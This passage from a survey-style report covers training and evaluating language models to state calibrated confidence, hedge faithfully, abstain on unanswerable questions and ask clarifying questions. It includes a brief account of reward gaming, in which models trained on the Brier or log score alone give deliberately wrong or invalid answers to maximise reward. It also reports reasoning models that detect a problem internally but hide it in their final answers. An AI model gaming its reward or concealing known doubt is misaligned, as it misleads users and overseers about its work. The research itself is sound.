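
An accuracy reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so training doesn't correct that confidence. Yona and colleagues also point to growing evidence that pretrained models represent their uncertainty well and that later training degrades this signal by concentrating probability on a few preferred answers.

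Ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy mostly left existing overconfidence in place in these three models, though the effect varied. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence, so 0.40 means a typical gap of 40 percentage points. On question sets outside the training data, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, and stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B. MIT EECS quotes Isha Puri, a co-lead author, as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration, which fits the Qwen2.5-7B result better than the other two.

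### Why honesty earns the most under RLCR

Damani and colleagues' remedy is RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from work on weather forecasts in 1950. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

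p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. Any other q lowers the average score by (q − p)². At p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20 and stating 30% scores 0.27.

The model still has an incentive to be accurate because its expected reward, p², increases with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance. Without the separate point for a right answer, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

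The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, can cause the same problem. Its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If a right answer also earns one point, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a higher expected score than an honest attempt whenever p, the chance that the honest answer is right, is below about 0.65. In a test where the model had to predict random draws from five options, the model trained with the logarithmic score chose an invalid option almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34.4% right. The danger depends on the task, however, since on HotpotQA the model trained with the logarithmic score avoided the problem and reached 59.5% accuracy.

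RLCR's reward also favours discrimination, as Model A from the 100-question example shows. It gets 50 of the 60 shared answers and 10 of the 40 guesses right, for a total of 60.

| Confidence that Model A states | Total RLCR reward |
|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | 20 |
| 99% on the shared answers, 90% on the guesses | 26 |
| 60% on every answer | 36 |
| 83% on the shared answers, 25% on the guesses | 44 |
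| 100% on the right answers, 0% on the wrong ones | 60 |

The last three rows are all perfectly calibrated, but the reward rises as the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, one in another third and neither in the rest, so the model could only guess at many answers. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six question sets not in the training data.

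| Method | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Right, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

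RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while losing less than one point of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still about 21 points off. Discrimination improved less than calibration, and both of RLCR's AUROC values fall just short of the 0.70–0.85 that Yona and colleagues collected for other signals. On HotpotQA, the accuracy-trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, although they were badly calibrated. Their AUROC was only 0.60 on the other datasets, so RLCR's advantage in ranking answers appears mainly on unfamiliar questions.

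Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses shortened from 249 tokens to 113. A model trained with a three-valued reward that gives half a point for abstaining still had an error of 0.31, probably because this reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above one threshold.

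In mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 example analyses before RLCR lowered the error to 0.08 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

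Weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence also beat a plain majority vote across seven question sets. But on unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

Other researchers have had less success. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward left Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence at 0.91–0.93 through 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned. Stated confidence may be slow to change partly because the formula penalizes this much overconfidence only slightly. On a question with a 75% chance of success, claiming 92% instead of 75% lowers the expected reward by only 0.03 points. Fine-tuning the model to state the confidence that a probe estimated from its activations worked better, with a calibration error of 0.031. *The Hitchhiker's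 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as the correct incentive for calibration but not a guarantee of it, so developers still need to check the result on questions held out from training. A successor to RLCR, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

### A threshold set by the user

Researchers at ByteDance, Carnegie Mellon and Fudan University presented behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning at ICLR 2026. The method starts from the user's risk threshold, t. The first version put t and the matching error penalty, t/(1 − t), in the prompt, and varied t at random during training. The value of t had little effect on the model, which abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

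In the second version, the model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below t. To train this model, the researchers average its score over every possible threshold. For each t, they give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds t. The program answers at all thresholds up to q and abstains above it. The thresholds above q contribute q − q² to the average, and those below it contribute q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. The totals are

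- 2q − q² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Honest confidence therefore gives the best average result for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Training on thresholds given in the prompt can also work. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and beat RLCR with an external threshold on both of its summary measures.

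The ByteDance researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They compared it with larger models from 2025, which they only prompted to state their confidence. The last column, which can be calculated from the published results, gives the number of right answers per wrong answer, first when the model answers everything and then averaged over all thresholds.

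| Model | Right if it answers everything | AUROC | Calibration error | Right answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.7 → 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 1.1 → 1.9 |
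| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 2.1 → 2.6 |

The paper's main comparison uses the logarithm of the improvement in the ratio of right answers to errors, which was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. Thresholds therefore multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The small model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5 still gave more right answers per error.

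The ability carried over only partly to facts. On SimpleQA, the small model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and remained badly overconfident. Its calibration error was 0.46, whereas stating 6% confidence on every answer would have brought the error close to zero. The paper describes the model's calibration error as on par with those of frontier models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.45.

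### Flags on single claims

The same researchers also trained models to attach a confidence level and a short explanation to each step of a solution. A program then highlights the steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold, but leaves them in because later steps depend on earlier ones.

The training data shows only whether the final answer is right, so the step confidences have to be combined into one number before the reward can be applied. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence in individual steps. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence on every step, the product is 11%, which is suitably low even though the model is fairly confident in every step. The minimum is 11% only if the least confident step is at 11%, so using it instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step.

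When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the small model had an AUROC of 0.79 after training with the minimum and 0.74 after training with the product, up from 0.62 before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.72. However, 89% of Gemini's steps were right, compared with 54% for the small model trained with the minimum.

### Putting confidence into words

People usually express doubt with words such as "probably". Yona and colleagues call a model's uncertainty faithful when such words match its internal confidence. They measure that confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking how often it contradicts its original answer. When a faithful model says "I am confident", it would probably give the same answer again.

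Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, while faithfulness measures how closely the wording of each answer matches the model's internal state. A model that says "probably" every time can be calibrated on average but unfaithful on almost every question. The invented samples for the Toledo question show the opposite case. The wording in that example follows a scale that *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) took from research on how people interpret phrases like "probably".

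| Phrasing | Most common answer | Share of samples | Faithful wording | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Belmopan | 60% | Likely | No |
| Which town is the capital of Toledo District in Belize? | Punta Gorda | 80% | Quite likely | Yes |
| From which town is Toledo District, Belize, administered? | Punta Gorda | 60% | Likely | Yes |
| Toledo District capital? | Belmopan | 90% | Very likely | No |

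All four hedges are faithful, but the strongest one accompanies a wrong answer.

Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness easier to achieve than reliable error detection, because a model needs only to report something about itself, but models still do it badly by default. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 models on ten datasets. Each claim's score is 1 minus the gap between how decisive the claim sounds and how confident the model is. The scores are averaged over equal bands of confidence, so 1 is perfect and wording unrelated to confidence scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged 0.36–0.54. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this to only 0.50–0.62, even with the best of four prompts for each dataset.

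MetaFaith does better by having one model write instructions for another to reflect on its confidence before answering. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those from a simple request for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy made the wording much less faithful, with scores of 0.10–0.29. Developers therefore need to measure faithfulness and calibration separately.

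Fine-tuning can build in the habit. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, had already trained models on hedges derived from the models' own confidence, with calibration as the goal. Eikema and colleagues aim for faithfulness instead:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question.
2. Split each answer into claims. Short answers usually contain only one.
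3. For each claim, find the share of the other samples that don't contradict it.
4. Look up the hedge for that share and have another model work it into the claim.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer, and fine-tune the original model on all the new answers.

The method needs no answer key, and training on every sample helps preserve the model's original mix of answers. It raised OLMo2 13B's faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, while prompting reached 0.58. Faithfulness was 0.76–0.77 on two question sets not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset and the version of the method.

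The tuned model described 54% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible", terms from the low end of the scale. Disagreement between samples shows only that the model is guessing, but a reader would take these terms as a denial. "My best guess is" would be clearer. Faithfulness was still 0.80 with a different set of hedges, so developers have some freedom to choose better wording.

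### Hedges in ordinary answers

Most users see only the hedges a model produces without being asked. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied these hedges in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail removed, and two of the researchers coded the wording of the answers.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). A user who rejected every hedged answer would reduce the error rate among the remaining answers from about 44% to 40%, but would lose 11% of the right answers.

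The missing details don't explain the result, because the models hedged only 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions. Other features of the study may make the models look more overconfident than they are. The study counted answers with weak qualifiers such as "likely" as unhedged, and its instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats. It also tested no closed models and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting.

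### How people respond to stated uncertainty

A good hedge should make people rely less on wrong answers without making them reject right ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which is a choice to act on advice, from trust, which is an attitude. Hedges can change either without improving decisions.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews one experiment in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In another, showing the system's confidence didn't improve decisions because users struggled with the same cases as the system. Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but that the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Users may therefore ignore a model's hedges, even good ones, if it is often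 wrong when it claims to be sure.

Where the warning appears also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with human participants, compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens, relations and whole answers. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Marks on relations and marks on whole answers both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Even accurate marks on single claims therefore need testing with users.

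Other findings are more favourable. *U-Lens* (2026) cites studies in which the wording of uncertainty affected both people's performance on tasks and their trust, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which it made users more careful and human-AI teams more accurate. Hedges probably help most when they distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the user can check the doubtful ones another way.

### Objections to hedged answers

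One objection is that users prefer confident answers, so a company that adds hedges will lose them to a competitor. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work, and that a long answer can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain and leave the rest unhedged. The evidence on preferences is mixed, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people put more trust in answers that expressed medium uncertainty. The commercial pressure remains, though, because neither point shows that people would choose a more cautious product over time.

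A second objection is that hedging every answer gives the user no useful information. This is correct, but both RLCR and the faithfulness score penalise uniform hedging when the model's confidence varies. A harder problem is that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Its hedges would look sensible on average without reflecting its confidence in the particular answer. Yona and colleagues therefore call for tests of whether a model's hedges actually depend on its internal state. They add that a useful hedge should give the reason for the doubt, since "I don't recall the date" and "it depends which Toledo you mean" call for different responses from the user.

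The most serious objection is that a model that honestly reports a mistaken belief still misleads. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. Measuring internal confidence by repeated sampling also misses errors that a model makes every time.

RLCR can correct some of these errors because it trains confidence against an answer key. If a model is consistently wrong about district capitals, the reward trains it to state low confidence on such questions even when its sampled answers are the same. This correction depends on similar questions being in the training data. Faithful tuning doesn't provide it, so a user who reads "very likely Belmopan" needs evidence from outside the model, such as a search result or a second model's answer, to discover the mistake.

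## Questions that cannot be answered as asked

A question may have no answer as asked for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What is wrong | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | How long does a football match last? | Ask which sport, or answer for both: 90 minutes of play in association football, 60 in American football |
| Missing information | My vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for my dog. How much should I give her? | Ask for the dog's weight, and explain that the dose is 5 mg for each kilogram |
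| False premise | When did Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars? | Say that nobody has been to Mars and that Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969 |
| Nobody has settled the matter | Who was Jack the Ripper? | Say that nobody knows, and outline the main suspects and the evidence |
| Matter of opinion | What is Pink Floyd's best album? | Describe what people admire in the leading candidates, without presenting one view as fact |

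A bare "I don't know" would mislead most of these users. It would imply that a date for the Mars landing exists, and it would leave the dog's owner unaware that only the dog's weight is missing. Even for the Jack the Ripper question, "nobody knows" is more useful, because the user then knows not to expect an answer elsewhere. Models often make the opposite mistake. According to Li and colleagues, they give arbitrary answers to ambiguous questions and one-sided answers to controversial ones.

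### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

The question about the dog is adapted from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Five of its six categories match the cases above. The sixth covers questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained. A model with a search tool can answer these, so they belong with questions about facts the model doesn't know.

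Seventeen of the datasets already existed. Kirichenko and colleagues made the other three from mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. They count any response that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for details or a correction of a false premise. The score therefore doesn't distinguish these useful responses from a bare "I don't know". A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as an abstention or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

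The models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters. They abstained on almost all the unanswerable questions in one small set of well-known unknowns, but on almost none of those in a medical dataset. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, often because they invented the missing details. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

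Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers also reduced abstention in another model family, Tülu 3, which fits the hallucination tax that Song, Shi and Zhao measured. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study, similarly found that reasoning models internally detected that a problem had no solution but did not report it. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

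AbstentionBench labels each question as either answerable or unanswerable. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that a model therefore loses credit when it honestly abstains on a solvable problem beyond its ability.

### Results for 2026 models

The weakness persists in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families, including Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did on a sample of the same questions. The gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was also wider than in the non-reasoning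 versions of the models. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones, even though they had usually detected that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore reward a model for stopping once it has noticed the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and the k-th is the first to mention that something is missing, the reward is

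0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

A model that correctly abstains scores 0.63 if it identifies the gap in sentence 10 but continues to sentence 40, and 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. Training four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters this way improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 under a simple length penalty.

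Closed models differ widely in how often they reject nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. In several model families, turning on reasoning lowered the score. But because every question is nonsense, a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges.

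Tests that include answerable questions show whether a model abstains selectively:

- *SAGE-QA* (2026) used questions about short passages, some of which lacked the answer. Frontier models answered 8.5–11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open models without extra training answered 29–51%.
- *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with a wrong one. This raised abstention by only 5 points on average across eight models. With the right option present, abstention already ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra.
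- *EarthRecord* (2026) asked about satellite images. Both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra abstained in at least 35 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. On one group of answerable questions, however, Opus abstained in 4.2% of runs and Astra in 38.8%, mostly without looking at an image.
- *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removed right options. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17–54% of the resulting questions, depending on the subject, and Qwen models answered 90–100%.

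A model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions is hard to interpret without its rate on matching answerable ones. The rate also depends on the answer choices. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers withheld the data needed for a set of scientific tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the original answer 85% of the time. When they added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", that share fell to 37%. Opus chose the new option in 59% of these runs and never chose it when it had the data.

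Even selective abstention doesn't prove that a model has identified what makes a question unanswerable. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small models questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. A vague instruction to decline questions that "should not be answered" raised abstention by 18–41 points, almost as much as an instruction about missing evidence.

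### Rewarding a model for naming the gap

*Abstain-R1* trains a model to say what is missing as well as to abstain. One example states that cos(arctan(x)) = x for some positive x and asks for x² + y. A good response points out that the problem never defines y. The training has three stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes about 4,600 example responses to questions from AbstentionBench. For unanswerable questions, it abstains and names the gap or asks for the missing detail.
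2. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these examples.
3. They continue with reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems that Song, Shi and Zhao built, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

On answerable problems, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On unanswerable problems, it gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for naming the right gap, which a second small model judges by comparing the explanation with a reference. Correct formatting earns a separate point.

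These numbers determine how sure the model must be that a problem is defective. Let u be the chance that it has no answer, p the chance of solving it if it has one, and m the chance of naming the gap correctly. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

u(0.3 + 0.7m) > (1 − u)(1 + p)

At p = 0.5, a model that names the gap correctly 80% of the time should abstain when u is above 64%. The threshold rises to 83% if the model can never name the gap. The reward doesn't train the model to admit ignorance, because "I don't know" scores worse than a wrong answer on any problem that has a solution.

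The test has about 2,900 questions. The first two columns of results cover answerable questions and the last two cover unanswerable ones.

| Model | Right | Abstained wrongly | Abstained correctly | Abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
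| Abstain-R1, trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1, without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and more often explained why. But adding five examples to the prompt gave the original 3-billion-parameter model much of the same improvement. Rewarding the model for explaining why a question was unanswerable added only about five points, because it already did so 50.2% of the time when trained without that reward.

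The researchers conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the original model, but the version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 points higher than Abstain-R1 on answerable ones. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 withheld about as many right answers as wrong ones. The main test also draws on the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples. On two benchmarks not used in training, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 9 to 10 points, compared with 59 points on the main test.

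### Learning to ask

Abstain-R1 leaves out questions whose wording is ambiguous. A model can respond to these by asking what the user means, but ordinary preference training discourages this. Raters see only the next response, and a complete answer looks better to them than a clarifying question, even if the answer assumes the wrong interpretation.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead rate a response by what happens after the user replies:

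1. Take a question for which different people gave different answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, have a second model write each user's reply.
4. Have an answering model respond to each reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. Score the direct answer the same way, and let it win ties so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.
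6. Train the model to prefer the higher-scoring responses, using direct preference optimization.

In the football question, one user means association football and another means American football. Answering "90 minutes" satisfies only one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy both and score 1. Asking whether they mean a professional match doesn't separate the two readings, so it doesn't improve the score.

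The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 1,960 questions. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that users wanted with the share of wanted answers that the model gave.

| Training | Model's turns per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, trained on examples | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, with an ordinary preference model | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always ask, with simulated outcomes | 2 | 36.5 |
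| Choose whether to ask, with simulated outcomes | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Simulating the outcome taught the model to ask better questions, but was less successful at teaching it when to ask. With Llama 2, decisions about whether to ask matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Asking also raised F1 on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9 with Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a further benefit of clarification, but it may partly be an artefact, because the simulated user knows the answer and can give hints that a real user couldn't.

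Newer work still relies on simulated users. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to simulate the user, and compares its method with one that lets the developer set a penalty for each question.

### Asking or assuming

If each question carries a penalty, we can calculate when asking is worthwhile. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a question has a penalty of 0.2 for the user's time. If the model assumes the likelier reading without asking, the expected penalty is 0.3, so asking is better. Answering without asking is better only when the likelier reading has a probability above 80%.

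The model can also state its assumption, as in "In association football, a match lasts 90 minutes." A user who notices that the assumption is wrong can correct it, which reduces the penalty from 1 to perhaps 0.2. If half of users notice, the average penalty for a wrong assumption is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

| Chance of the likelier reading | Assume silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
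| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

When the likelier reading has a 70% chance of being correct, stating the assumption is therefore slightly better than asking. The two are equally good when that chance is two in three, and asking is better when it is lower. In general, if c is the loss from asking a question and w is the average loss from a wrong stated assumption, the model should state its assumption when the chance of the likelier reading exceeds 1 − c/w.

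How sure the model should be before it guesses depends heavily on the harm a wrong guess would do. If a wrong guess about the dog's weight does 10 units of harm on average, the model should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. If both answers fit in one sentence, as with football, giving both may be better than guessing or asking. Models rarely state their assumptions, so a developer usually has to request this in the prompt or train the model to do it.

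### Labels that expire

A question labelled unanswerable can later become answerable. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Since then, a test item that calls the conjecture unsettled has penalised models that answer correctly and rewarded models with outdated knowledge. In training data, the same label teaches a model to withhold a known result.

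Other labels become outdated for different reasons. AbstentionBench labels some questions unanswerable because their answers changed after the latest training cut-off among the tested models. A model trained later, or one with a search tool, may answer them correctly. The premise that someone has landed on Mars is false today but may become true, whereas a mathematics problem with a missing quantity stays unanswerable.

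Outdated labels affect results most on small test sets. The set of well-known unknowns in AbstentionBench has only 46 questions, so one outdated label can change a model's accuracy on it by about two percentage points. Test designers can reduce these errors by storing a date and a source with every "unanswerable" label, searching for new answers before each round of testing, and removing or relabelling the items that have changed. They also need to rescore earlier results on the corrected set. Otherwise, a newer model that has learned the answer to a question may appear to have become worse at abstaining.

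## Combining the measures and testing the result

When a question arrives, a system can answer, think longer, search, ask the user or abstain. It can choose in this order:

1. Check the question. If its premise is false, say so. If it has several readings, ask which one the user means or state an assumption.
2. Estimate p, the chance that an answer from memory is right, with a signal that the developer has tested on similar questions.
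3. Estimate how much thinking or searching would raise p, and what each would cost. Thinking suits multi-step questions and well-documented facts. Searching suits recent, obscure or private ones.
4. Take the action with the highest expected score.
5. After thinking or searching, estimate p again. Take into account whether the retrieved text is sufficient and whether it conflicts with the model's memory.
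6. Answer if p is above the threshold t, in words that match the confidence. Otherwise abstain and say what is missing.

A model's harness is the program that runs the model's searches and other tools. Yona and colleagues argue that a harness with no access to the model's uncertainty has to make these choices using rules of thumb about the type of question.

The table applies step 4 to a question about the capital of Toledo District, using invented figures. Thinking deducts 0.02 points and searching deducts 0.25. The system can't distinguish a good search result from a bad one.

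| Action | Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Think, then answer | 0.70 | **0.68** | 0.38 | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Search, then answer | 0.90 | 0.65 | **0.55** | **0.35** | −0.25 |
| Abstain | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The best action depends on the error penalty, L. With no penalty, thinking is enough. At L = 1 and L = 3 the search is worthwhile, and at L = 9 even a 90% chance of being right is too low to justify answering.

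### 1,000 questions under four policies

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. The model reliably knows the answers to 600, and whether it answers another 100 correctly depends on how they are phrased. It doesn't know the answers to 200 more, but a search could find them. The last 100 have no answer as asked. "Retrieval only" searches for every question and always answers. "Abstention only" never searches. "Both" searches for every question and abstains if it is still unsure. The table gives assumed numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

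| Questions | No measure | Retrieval only | Abstention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 reliably known | 590 / 10 / 0 | 585 / 15 / 0 | 560 / 5 / 35 | 575 / 8 / 17 |
| 100 phrasing-dependent | 50 / 50 / 0 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 35 / 20 / 45 | 80 / 5 / 15 |
| 200 unknown but findable | 10 / 190 / 0 | 150 / 50 / 0 | 5 / 45 / 150 | 140 / 12 / 48 |
| 100 unanswerable as asked | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 30 / 70 | 0 / 35 / 65 |
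| Total | 650 / 350 / 0 | 820 / 180 / 0 | 600 / 100 / 300 | 795 / 60 / 145 |

Any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, and a correction or clarifying question counts as an abstention. The scores below include no penalty for searching.

| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 650 | 300 | −400 | 100% |
| Retrieval only | 820 | 640 | 280 | 100% |
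| Abstention only | 600 | 500 | 300 | 25% |
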